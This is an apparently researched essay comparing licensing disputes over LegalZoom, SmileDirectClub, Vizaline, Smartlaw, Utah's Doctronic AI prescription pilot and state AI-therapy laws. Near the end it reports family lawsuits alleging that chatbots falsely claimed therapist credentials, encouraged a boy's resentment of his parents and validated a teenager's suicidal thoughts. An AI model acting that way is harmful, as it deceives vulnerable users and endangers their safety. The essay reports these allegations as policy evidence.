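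Customers answer questions on LegalZoom's website, which puts the answers into a template for a will, a deed or the founding documents of a company. The North Carolina State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, opened an inquiry into LegalZoom in 2003 and closed it within months for lack of evidence that the company was practising law. According to the North Carolina Superior Court's *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. The North Carolina State Bar* (2014), the bar reopened the question in 2007 and told the company to stop in May 2008.

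In its *Letter of Caution* (2008), a North Carolina State Bar committee reasoned that someone who picks a template and its clauses for a customer exercises legal judgment, "even if that judgment is part of an automated software design system." Its argument was entirely about the definition of legal practice. It mentioned at least four North Carolina customers for whom LegalZoom had filed company papers, but none harmed by a faulty document.

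LegalZoom kept selling documents, and for more than four years the bar did not ask a court to stop it. But bar officials in other states obtained copies of the letter and cited it in their own investigations. In 2010 LegalZoom asked to register a prepaid plan in North Carolina that would give subscribers access to licensed lawyers. The bar replied that the application was incomplete, partly because it did not list the participating lawyers. It also objected that the plan offered a discount on the documents the bar had told LegalZoom to stop preparing. Without registration, LegalZoom could not sell the plan in the state.

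LegalZoom sued the North Carolina State Bar in September 2011, asking a state court to declare its documents lawful. In June 2015 it added a $10.5 million federal antitrust suit, based on the ruling against the state's dental board four months earlier, according to the ABA Journal's *LegalZoom resolves $10.5M antitrust suit against North Carolina State Bar*. That suit also made claims against individuals personally. The two sides settled that October. The timing suggests that the antitrust claim helped, although legislators had also been urging them to compromise.

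The 2015 settlement in *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar*, in North Carolina Superior Court, let LegalZoom continue if a lawyer licensed in the state reviewed every template, including each clause that might appear in a finished document. LegalZoom had to let customers see the template or the document before they paid, and tell them these were no substitute for a lawyer. It could not disclaim liability or require them to take disputes to another state. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, and each paid its own costs. Both agreed to support a bill that would settle the question by statute.

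Some lawyers thought the State Bar had conceded too much to LegalZoom. *NC State Bar-LegalZoom Settlement Sets Stage For Legislative Action* (Rawlings, 2016) reported that property lawyers in the state's voluntary bar association objected that customers wouldn't understand the documents they were shown and might have no claim against the lawyer who had reviewed the template. Both are fair points, but the same lawyers also worried openly that LegalZoom would take work from their members. Mark Merritt, the State Bar's president-elect, said that some legislators wanted "specific examples of the harm" that a ban would prevent.

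In *North Carolina HB 436* (2016), the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice recommended that any conditions in the bill be narrow and suggested that the exemption also cover similar products that were not websites. The legislature passed the exemption that year with most of the settlement's terms. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Exemption and additional requirements for website providers* (2016) still requires providers to register with the State Bar, but the bar may not refuse them and may charge no more than $100 initially and $50 a year after that.

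The review requirement costs little because a lawyer checks each template once. If she spends 20 hours on a will template at $300 an hour and 10,000 people use it, the review adds 60 cents to each will. A chatbot writes each will from scratch, so a lawyer has no fixed set of clauses to approve in advance, and the chatbot's maker would struggle to meet the condition that made LegalZoom legal.

Lienguard did worse against the same regulator. It charged $495 to prepare and file a mechanic's lien, the claim that an unpaid builder can make on a property. According to JD Supra's *Business Court Makes North Carolina Safe For Construction Lawyers*, the State Bar sent Lienguard a cease-and-desist letter in 2010 and sued after the company ignored it. Lienguard complained of a "monopolistic crusade", but the state's business court ruled for the bar in 2014. The dentists did not lose in the Supreme Court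 until a year later, so Lienguard could not threaten the bar with antitrust damages as credibly as LegalZoom later did.

### Scanning teeth in Georgia and California

SmileDirectClub sold clear plastic teeth aligners for much less than an orthodontist would charge. A technician in a shop scanned the customer's teeth, and a state-licensed dentist reviewed the images remotely and prescribed the aligners. The Georgia Board of Dentistry amended its rules to require a dentist to be physically present for the scan, which removed much of the saving. SmileDirectClub sued the board's members.

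Georgia had a procedure meant to provide the active supervision that North Carolina's dentists had lacked. The governor reviewed rules that boards adopted, and he had certified this one, so the board's members claimed immunity (Midpage 2021). A trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and in August 2020 three appeals judges agreed. The members had relied on the governor's power and duty to supervise, whether or not he had actually done so (Justia, *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle*, 2020). The judges held that this showed only potential supervision, which the Supreme Court had already found insufficient in the title insurance case.

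In December the full court voted to rehear the case, and *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2020) vacated their ruling, so other courts don't have to follow it. The next July, Judge Jordan (2021) wrote for the full court that board members could not appeal at that stage and had to wait for a final judgment. The full court therefore never decided whether the governor's signature was enough. A board in Georgia, Florida or Alabama, the three states the court covers, may now have to defend an antitrust suit to the end before an appeals court will consider its immunity. This gives companies with money some leverage and honest board members a reason to want better supervision from the start.

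SmileDirectClub and one of its dentists sued members of California's dental board in 2019 over an investigation they described as a campaign to drive the company out. A trial judge dismissed the suit. A federal appeals court revived the antitrust claim in 2022, but held only that the company had alleged enough to continue. SmileDirectClub filed for bankruptcy in September 2023 and closed that December, leaving some customers in the middle of treatment.

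The courts did not weigh evidence of harm in these appeals, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The scan carries about as much risk as taking a photograph. The serious safety argument is that a dentist who sees the patient may notice loose teeth or diseased gums that make aligners a bad idea. Some of the company's customers complained of damaged teeth or teeth that no longer met properly. Dentists' concern about remote treatment is therefore more than a pretext, but evidence would still be needed that such injuries were more common than with ordinary orthodontics and that a dentist's presence at the scan would have prevented them.

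### Surveyors and map software in Mississippi

Property deeds often describe land in words, as a series of distances and directions. Vizaline, a small Mississippi company, wrote software that turned these descriptions into lines on a satellite photograph, and sold the results to community banks that wanted to check the land securing their loans. The company took no field measurements. According to Midpage, Vizaline did not call its product a legal survey, and told customers to hire a licensed surveyor if the lines didn't fit together.

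In 2017 Mississippi's licensing board for engineers and surveyors sued Vizaline in state court for surveying without a licence. The board wanted the court to close the business and hand over its profits. Vizaline responded with a federal suit, arguing that a drawing made from public information is speech protected by the First Amendment. The trial judge dismissed the federal suit, ruling that licensing rules were exempt from First Amendment review.

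The appeals court reversed the trial judge in February 2020. Judge Duncan (2020) relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision that refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the licensing law restricted speech or only conduct, and how strictly to review it. It did not hold that Mississippi had violated Vizaline's rights.

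*Innovative Mississippi Analytics Firm Free to Expand Its Business* (2020), from the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented Vizaline, reports that a state court approved an agreement that December allowing the company to operate and narrowing the board's definition of surveying. The appeals court had decided only whether the Constitution applied, so it had not needed evidence that a bank or a landowner had been misled. A bank that mistook Vizaline's drawing for a survey could lose money, but the company's disclaimers and referrals to surveyors already addressed that risk.

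Unlike an antitrust claim, a free-speech claim can also succeed against a legislature's own statute. But it is much less useful for defending a tool that does something other than produce words or images, such as a program that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy.

### A German bar and a contract generator

Smartlaw, a service from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked customers mostly multiple-choice questions and assembled a contract from prewritten clauses. Hamburg's bar, a public body to which the city's lawyers must belong, considered Smartlaw an unauthorised legal service. The bar couldn't order the publisher to stop, so it had to sue under Germany's unfair competition law, as a business would sue a rival.

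A Cologne court ruled for the Hamburg bar against the Smartlaw contract generator in October 2019, a higher court there reversed the decision in June 2020, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, sided with the publisher on September 9, 2021. German law defines a legal service as work on another person's specific affairs that requires a legal assessment of the individual case. The Federal Court found that the program did no such work, because its clauses covered common situations in standard wording, like those in a book of forms, and customers did not expect anyone to examine their own case. The Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Urteil des BGH zum Smartlaw-Vertragsgenerator* (2021), the bar's statement that day, reported this reasoning and noted that the service had advertised an individual contract produced in cooperation with a lawyer. According to Koster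 (2021), the generator was not an unauthorised legal service, so offering it was not unfair competition either.

Evidence of harm was not formally relevant in this case or in Pennsylvania's suit over Character.AI. The bar only had to show that the service fell within the definition. However, the German statute is meant to protect people from bad legal advice, and a generator can cause that kind of harm if a customer misunderstands a question and gets an unsuitable clause.

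The Federal Court's ruling may not apply to a chatbot. *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case* stresses that it concerned a pre-programmed generator. A program that reads a tenant's account of her dispute and writes a letter to her landlord comes much closer to assessing an individual case, and its users may well expect it to assess theirs.

### How the disputes ended and who could afford them

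| Tool | Length of the dispute | Ending | Evidence of harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teladoc | June 2011 to November 2017 | A new state law, after two federal rulings for the company | Doctors' anecdotes and a misdescribed study |
| LegalZoom | May 2008 to October 2015 | A settlement, then a state law in 2016 | None in the letter ordering it to stop |
| SmileDirectClub in Georgia | 2018 to at least July 2021 | No appeals ruling on the rule itself; the company closed in 2023 | Not weighed on appeal |
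| Vizaline | 2017 to December 2020 | A settlement, after a free-speech ruling | Not weighed on appeal |
| Smartlaw | 2019 to September 2021 | A judgment for the publisher | Not needed for the claim |

Only the German case ended with a judgment on whether the tool was lawful. In the United States, court rulings mostly changed each side's bargaining position. Pitman's injunction kept Teladoc in business while it lobbied, and the appeals ruling for Vizaline made the surveyors' board more likely to lose if it kept litigating. Legislators or the parties themselves then decided what the tool could do.

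The final conditions were mostly milder than the regulators' first demands. Texas replaced a compulsory visit with an ordinary standard of care and a report to the patient's doctor, and North Carolina replaced a ban with a requirement that a lawyer review templates. These conditions seem close to what a careful supervisor might have chosen at the beginning. It is harder to know whether they were strict enough, because nobody seems to have measured how LegalZoom's customers fared before or after 2016. North Carolina's legislature did plan a review, which the UNC School of Government recorded as due by June 2018.

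The companies that held out had unusual resources. Teladoc's revenue quadrupled between 2012 and 2014, and 23 percent of its 2014 revenue came from Texas, so it had a strong reason to fight. Its bankers had also advised that its planned share sale would not go ahead if the rule took effect. LegalZoom operated nationwide and could absorb setbacks in individual states. It paid $20,000 in costs in Washington State, and in Missouri it paid the other side's lawyers and changed its site, according to Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won*. Smartlaw belonged to an international publisher. Vizaline was small, but the Institute for Justice represented it for free.

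None of the five left the market because of the dispute, although Teladoc gave up video in Texas and LegalZoom went five years without its prepaid plan in North Carolina. These cases are weak evidence of how often boards drive tools out, because a maker that leaves quietly does not go to court. North Carolina's teeth whiteners, for example, gave up after the dentists' letters, and the FTC, not the whiteners, took the board to court.

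Suppose a board sends letters to 40 companies. Thirty-eight of them each earn $50,000 a year in profit in the state, and the other two each earn $400,000. A lawsuit would take five years and cost a company $500,000, and all 40 expect a settlement like LegalZoom's, in which each side pays its own lawyers. The 38 small companies would spend $500,000 to protect $250,000, so they leave the state even if they are sure they would win. The two large ones fight to protect $2 million each, and both win. Someone who read only the court records would conclude that the board always loses, even though it drove out 95 percent of the companies it wrote to.

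The records can also make boards look worse than they are. The State Bar's decision to drop its first LegalZoom inquiry in 2003 is known only because the parties later went to court over the second one. Boards may often review a new tool and leave it alone, or stop a dangerous one whose maker has no defence worth taking to court. To find out how often each happens, someone would have to collect the boards' complaint files and letters and follow up with every company that received a letter.

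Unlike many AI products, the five tools relied on decisions, text or measurements that people had supplied. Licensed doctors and dentists made the decisions at Teladoc and SmileDirectClub. LegalZoom and Smartlaw used clauses that people had written in advance, and Vizaline plotted distances and directions already in a deed. A company whose program decides for itself what to prescribe or advise can't rely on those facts, and a board has a stronger case for asking how often the program is wrong.

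## Was Utah's medical board protecting patients or physicians when it opposed AI prescription renewals?

In December 2025, the company Doctronic started renewing prescriptions in Utah with an AI program that judges whether a patient should stay on a drug (Deseret News, 2026). At first a physician had to approve each renewal, but the plan was to let the program work alone. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked officials to suspend the service, and the officials refused the next day. The dispute is unusually well documented because the letters, the contract, the board's minutes and some results are public. Utah's medical board only advises the officials who regulate medicine, whereas the boards in Texas and North Carolina could act against a company themselves.

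### How Utah waived its own rules

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in 2024. The office runs a regulatory sandbox, where it can waive specified rules for a limited time and monitor a company's test of a new service. A company applies with a safety plan, and the office negotiates terms together with the agency that enforces the rules. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, earlier agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. The office's director, Zach Boyd, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies apply when Utah law forbids their product or is unclear about it, and argue that legislators probably never meant to block it.

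The state announced the Doctronic pilot on January 6, 2026, but the contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed the previous October. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing laws, promised not to treat the program's renewals as unlicensed practice or to discipline Doctronic's physicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal. Without the second promise, the threat of discipline could have kept every doctor in the state away from the product. Patients kept their right to sue. The contract ran for 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more, and the AI office could end it at any time for any reason.

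The program may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed practitioner has already prescribed the drug. It covers about 190 common medicines, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood pressure pills. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The program checks her prescription against Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If her answers fit the guidelines, it sends the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes her to a Doctronic physician. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4 per renewal and a free video visit for patients the program turns down.

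Physician review becomes lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Medical Economics described a stricter first phase, with 250 reviewed decisions in each drug class. Under the contract, Doctronic's results would go to the state medical board, and the company described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn and write suitable policies. But board members learned of the pilot only after it had started.

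### Two letters in two days

Boyd came to the board's meeting on March 19. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* reports that several members told him the company was essentially practising medicine without a licence. They also asked who would be liable for mistakes. He told them individual physicians could not opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. The board's chair, Alan Smith, a family physician, said he was "very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths."

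On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that there are good reasons the law reserves refills for licensed practitioners. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because a practitioner has to adjust the dose, watch for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, patients may spend months or years on an outdated treatment. The members also objected that nobody had consulted them, and wanted people with medical training to review every such proposal before it started. "We must not allow AI or other financial motivations to override this obligation," they wrote, and said that this had happened. They asked for an immediate suspension pending further discussion and offered to help find safe uses of AI.

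Boyd and Mark Steinagel, director of the Utah Division of Professional Licensing, replied in the division's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They declined to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Doctronic had to report monthly, and the office could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes, and the office had adopted a large number of them. The two directors denied any interest in the company's profits. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. In a footnote, they objected that the board members should have agreed on their letter in a public meeting.

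The department also told KUER that state law did not require it to consult the board. That appears to be correct, but it doesn't explain why officials chose not to do so.

### What the state changed afterwards

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted several of the criticisms. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that a dispensing record lacks the laboratory results, diagnoses and hospital notes in a full medical record. This information matters most for patients with chronic illnesses, like those Doctronic serves.

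The office then compared the program with how clinics actually renew prescriptions. Covering doctors often approve requests from a queue without much individual review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed without asking the prescriber. The office therefore rejected a strict requirement for full records, which would have shut out many of the people the pilot was meant to help. By one estimate, 22.1 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why.

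The memo cites clinical concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public, and proposes tighter rules for several drugs. Doctronic would drop flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Before renewing three common drugs that prevent blood clots, the program would have to ask about bleeding and recent surgery and have current laboratory results on file. It could no longer renew short courses of steroids on its own. These proposals weaken the office's argument in the same memo that the list already left out the drugs for which a full medical record matters most.

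The board was also right to ask about liability. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. Its later slides for the board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list changes that include the removal of one drug, clearer liability terms and an outside check of the company's data.

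### How well did the program do?

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI program recommended renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and passed the other 280 to a physician, based on percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians accepted about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information on the other 65. A second physician then reviewed those 65. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two reviewers accepted 97 percent of all recommendations, which leaves about 22 that neither accepted. Physicians thought the program had been too cautious in about 87 of the 280 requests it passed on.

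The office says that physicians agreed with the program about as often as they agreed with one another. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and they judged each case on the information the program had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the program didn't ask about it, the reviewer would probably miss it too. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the program is safe to use without a physician. It urged the board to oppose such use until independent evidence supported it.

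Even a perfect record in phase one would prove little about rare errors. If physicians found no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be about 1.2 percent, because at that rate there is about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 250. Over 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 1,200 serious mistakes. Nobody knows whether that would be worse than ordinary practice, since the office concedes that national data on how carefully clinics review renewals are limited.

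The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tested the system by trying to misuse it had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that firm limits would stop the program from dispensing controlled substances. It acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

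### From renewals to first prescriptions

The Food and Drug Administration could have stepped in, since some lawyers think the program is a medical device, but it has signalled that it doesn't plan to, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the agency's permission. This left Utah's sandbox as the main check on the program. The ABC News article describes its overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. That is compatible with the state's account, in which doctors advised on the plan and other people made the decision.

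The state went on to admit more companies, and officials told the board that they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. In October, Utah added pilots for refills, pelvic floor therapy plans and first prescriptions of acne treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Doctors must still review every acne case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026), and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

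Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, had warned that a tool's scope tends to grow once people accept it. The acne pilot is a separate agreement with its own safeguards, but it came only nine months after the state had reassured people that AI would not issue new prescriptions.

The board has more contact with the office than it did in the spring, through a joint working group that was on its September agenda. Doctronic was still in phase one in August. The first 12 months of its contract ended in October 2026, so in December Doctronic can renew prescriptions under the waiver only if the office has granted the extension.

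### Evidence about the board's motives

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires policy to move toward the industry's interest, and Utah's policy mostly moved the other way. The record could show at most an attempt at capture.

The best evidence of a safety motive is that some of the board members' specific warnings held up. After members raised both subjects, the office changed its drug rules and sought changes to Doctronic's liability terms. Officials who wanted to avoid embarrassment would be unlikely to do that over imaginary problems. The letter asked for a pause rather than a permanent ban. Supporters of a suspension also included people without a competing business, such as Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree. Another was Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, which urged the AI office to defer to the board on medical questions. Speakers at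 the board's special meeting on AI in June included an academic who thought a sandbox could help balance the risks.

The financial motive also looks weaker than it did for North Carolina's dentists, because doctors often renew prescriptions without being paid for it. Suppose a clinic handles 1,000 renewals a year, 900 of them without a visit and 100 with a visit that costs $150. If an AI service takes a fifth of each, the clinic loses 20 visits, worth $3,000. It also avoids 180 unpaid renewals, which would take a doctor 15 hours at five minutes each. A doctor with a waiting list could fill those hours with more than $3,000 of appointments.

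A clinic with empty appointments would have reason to see AI renewals as competition, and physicians thinking ten years ahead might too. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, hopes the company's AI will eventually order tests and analyse results so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. Doctronic also sells video visits with its own physicians. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic doesn't alert a patient's regular doctor to a renewal, although the record does go to Surescripts. A doctor could object to this because she needs to know what her patient is taking, or because she fears losing the patient.

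Other parts of the record better fit a motive to protect physicians. The board wrote that every refill requires reassessment, but ordinary clinics often don't do this, and the board did not ask them to start. It therefore held the AI to a stricter standard than the profession, much as Allensworth saw in Tennessee. The board's letter includes no error rate or injury, and the board did not consider patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. It also asked the state to halt the pilot in its safest phase, when a physician was still approving every renewal.

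The signatures support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they first appear to. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes, March 19, 2026* (2026) list 12 practitioners and two public members. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed the letter, while one physician and both public members did not. Yet the board's *Meeting Minutes, May 21, 2026* (2026) record a unanimous vote to ratify the letter, with both public members present. The two explained that day why they hadn't signed, but the minutes don't give their reasons.

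The public record contains no complaints about lost fees like those that North Carolina's dentists sent to their board. This is some evidence against a financial motive, but minutes only summarise meetings, and the members wrote their letter outside one. Private messages might show what they discussed. On the available evidence, sincere concern for patients explains the letter better than income does, though the members also seem to have resented being ignored and taken a generous view of how carefully doctors handle refills. Kwak's concept of cultural capture describes this mixture fairly well, although Carpenter and Moss would still require proof of intent before calling it capture.

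The board's future decisions could provide a better test, because it can now comment on proposals before they start. If it opposes nearly all of them, however strong their data, the argument that it is protecting physicians will become much more convincing. If it supports some and attaches specific conditions to others, its real objection will seem to have been the lack of consultation.

### If the board had held a veto

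With a binding veto, the board would probably have stopped Doctronic in April, because 11 votes are a clear majority of 14. It might also have blocked the launch. Patients would have avoided whatever risk flecainide and the other disputed drugs posed under the original rules, but that risk was probably small because physicians were approving every renewal in that phase. The state would have lost only a small part of the five months of results if the board had vetoed the program in late April, but all of them if it had blocked the launch. Those results are weak, but they are better evidence about AI renewals in Utah than anything in the board's letter.

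A veto that no official could overrule would also have raised an antitrust problem. Practitioners control the board, so under the ruling against North Carolina's dental board, it would be immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. Doctronic could have sued, and the board could not have defended the veto by arguing that competition from AI was dangerous. The board might have replied that it was only declining to lift the legislature's existing ban on unlicensed prescribing. It isn't clear which side would have won, and a lawsuit would probably have outlasted the 12-month pilot.

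The company might instead have negotiated. If the board had been able to refuse, Doctronic and the AI office would have listened to it from the start, and the safeguards the office proposed in May might have been conditions of the launch. But the board could also have insisted indefinitely that a physician approve every renewal, which would have removed most of the saving.

The office could have obtained the same clinical advice without giving the board that power. The launch came at least five weeks after the contract was signed, so the office had time to send a list of 190 drugs to 14 people.

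## Who asked for the laws against AI therapy, and what do they forbid?

Utah officials let an AI program keep renewing prescriptions after most of the state's medical board objected. Legislatures in other states have been more willing to side with practitioners on psychotherapy. By December 2026, eight states had passed laws specifically about AI therapy or mental health chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont.

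Published counts are lower because they include different laws. Ruder's November list of seven bans leaves out Utah, which allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. Moen (2026) counts six in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a page on a mental health app's site. He includes Utah but leaves out any law he couldn't read on an official site, which probably explains why Colorado and Maine are missing. The Professions Cloud's *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026) also lists six, including Colorado and Maine but not Rhode Island and Vermont, which passed their laws in June.

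A larger group of statutes covers companion chatbots, which keep up a continuing relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with such laws, and nine of the laws take effect in 2027. They mostly require the bot to disclose that it is an AI, protect minors and respond properly to a user in crisis. Counting them as AI therapy laws could more than double the total.

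### What Illinois forbids

Illinois wrote the strict model that other states have copied, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. It requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy offered to the public, explicitly including therapy offered through online AI services. The act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is broad, since even a breathing exercise might improve an anxious person's mental health. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A recorded meditation course should therefore be exempt, but a chatbot that adapts its advice to what the user tells it may not be.

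The act also bars licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. They may use it for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding referrals, and for drafting treatment plans that they review and approve. If they use it on recorded or transcribed sessions, the client must first consent in writing.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act and can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. If it counted each subscriber as a separate violation, an app with 500 subscribers in Illinois could owe $5 million. Harm to users affects the size of the penalty but not whether the product is legal, so good trial results do not make a prohibited program lawful.

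Some makers responded by leaving. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the therapy app Ash had blocked new users in Illinois. Its maker complained that the state had banned apps like Ash but not the general chatbots that worried legislators.

### What the other states chose

Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word, according to Moen, and Vermont also requires a licensed professional to provide the therapy. The other three states that Moen describes took different approaches:

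| State | What a chatbot's maker may not do | What triggers the ban | Highest penalty per violation | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts | No licensed human | $10,000 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada | Present the program as a therapist or doctor, or program it specifically to provide mental health care | The claim or the purpose | $15,000 | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
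| Tennessee | Advertise the program as a qualified mental health professional | The claim | $5,000 | Consumer protection law, including suits by users |
| Utah | Conceal that it is an AI, sell users' health information or aim advertisements at them based on what they type | No ban on the service | $2,500 | Division of Consumer Protection |

Suppose a company sells a program that leads people with mild depression through written exercises and talks to them about their feelings. If it calls the program an "AI therapist", it breaks the law in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee. Renaming it a "mood coach" would probably make it legal in Tennessee, but probably not in Nevada, because the program is designed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. In Illinois, even hiring a psychologist to read every conversation wouldn't make it legal, because therapists may not let AI hold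 therapeutic conversations. In Utah, the company could sell the program if it followed the rules on disclosure, data and advertising.

None of these four laws makes legality depend on whether users get better or worse. Utah's comes closest, because a company that files a safety policy with the state gains a defence if officials later accuse it of breaking the law.

### Who asked for the laws

In Illinois, Representative Bob Morgan sponsored the bill, and the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for it. California's record is much fuller because its legislative committees publish the names of a bill's supporters and opponents. Senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 903 in January 2026 with the same title as the Illinois act.

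According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), four outside groups promoted California's Senate Bill 903 as its official sponsors. They were the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, an association of behavioural health providers, and the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The first two wrote that the bill would ensure that licensed professionals provided psychotherapy, "not AI Chatbots", and named five products, including Wysa and TherapistGPT.

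Padilla openly argued that the bill would protect consumers and also keep AI from replacing licensed professionals, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). The health workers' union had its own dispute with an employer, Kaiser Permanente, which it accused of using an automated algorithm to decide how urgently patients needed mental health care.

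Groups with no therapists' incomes to protect also backed the bill, including Mental Health America of California, the state's parent-teacher association, Alliance for Children's Rights and Oakland Privacy. Parents had good reason to want action after the deaths that the committee's analysis describes. The coalition fits Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists well, except that the two kinds of group worked together openly.

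The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. So did the state's hospital association, the technology industry group TechNet, and Teladoc, the company that had fought the Texas Medical Board. The doctors and hospitals argued that existing licensing laws already prohibited psychotherapy by AI, and that the bill would restrict tools that help direct patients to the right care. Their position also makes economic sense, because most doctors don't sell talk therapy and many work in clinics that could save money with automated screening.

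Technology companies also try to shape these laws. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that the companies were trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempted some of their key products. A legislature that ignored therapists could therefore end up with a bill that favoured the companies.

### The harms that legislators cited

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described three lawsuits by families. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI. His mother's suit alleges that a chatbot there falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. The parents of an autistic boy in Texas allege that a fictional psychologist on the same platform encouraged his resentment of them, and that he became violent. Adam Raine's family alleges that ChatGPT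 validated the 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help.

These are allegations, but they are serious enough to justify some kind of regulation. They are weaker evidence for a ban on therapy apps, because neither Character.AI nor ChatGPT was sold as therapy. A rule against false credentials would cover the characters in the first two cases. A duty to recognise a crisis and refer the user to help would directly address the danger in the third, and the companion chatbot laws impose that duty on some products. The Illinois act would cover ChatGPT only if the department or a court decided that OpenAI was offering therapy.

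In a survey the committee cited, more than 90 percent of psychiatrists and counsellors feared that companion chatbots would increase social withdrawal, interrupt healthy grieving or worsen delusions and self-harm among people in crisis. Half of the psychiatrists and more than 70 percent of the counsellors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall. They see patients whom a software company never meets, so their warnings deserve attention. But the survey measured only what they expected to happen, and the counsellors, the more worried group, also have more to lose from competition with cheap chatbots.

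Many people who use chatbots would otherwise get no therapy. The committee reported that nearly half of American adults with mental health needs face barriers such as cost, stigma and a shortage of providers. Senator Steve Padilla's office acknowledged in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers.

### What the trials found

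The committee's evidence on therapy chatbots was thin and mostly old. It cited a 2017 trial in which 70 college students used either Woebot, a chatbot that gave scripted replies, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen significantly more among the Woebot users. The committee added that their anxiety had fallen, but so had the anxiety of the students who had only the book. In 2025, Woebot's maker closed its consumer app, which had served about 1.5 million people. The company blamed the difficulty of getting federal authorisation and competition from programs like ChatGPT.

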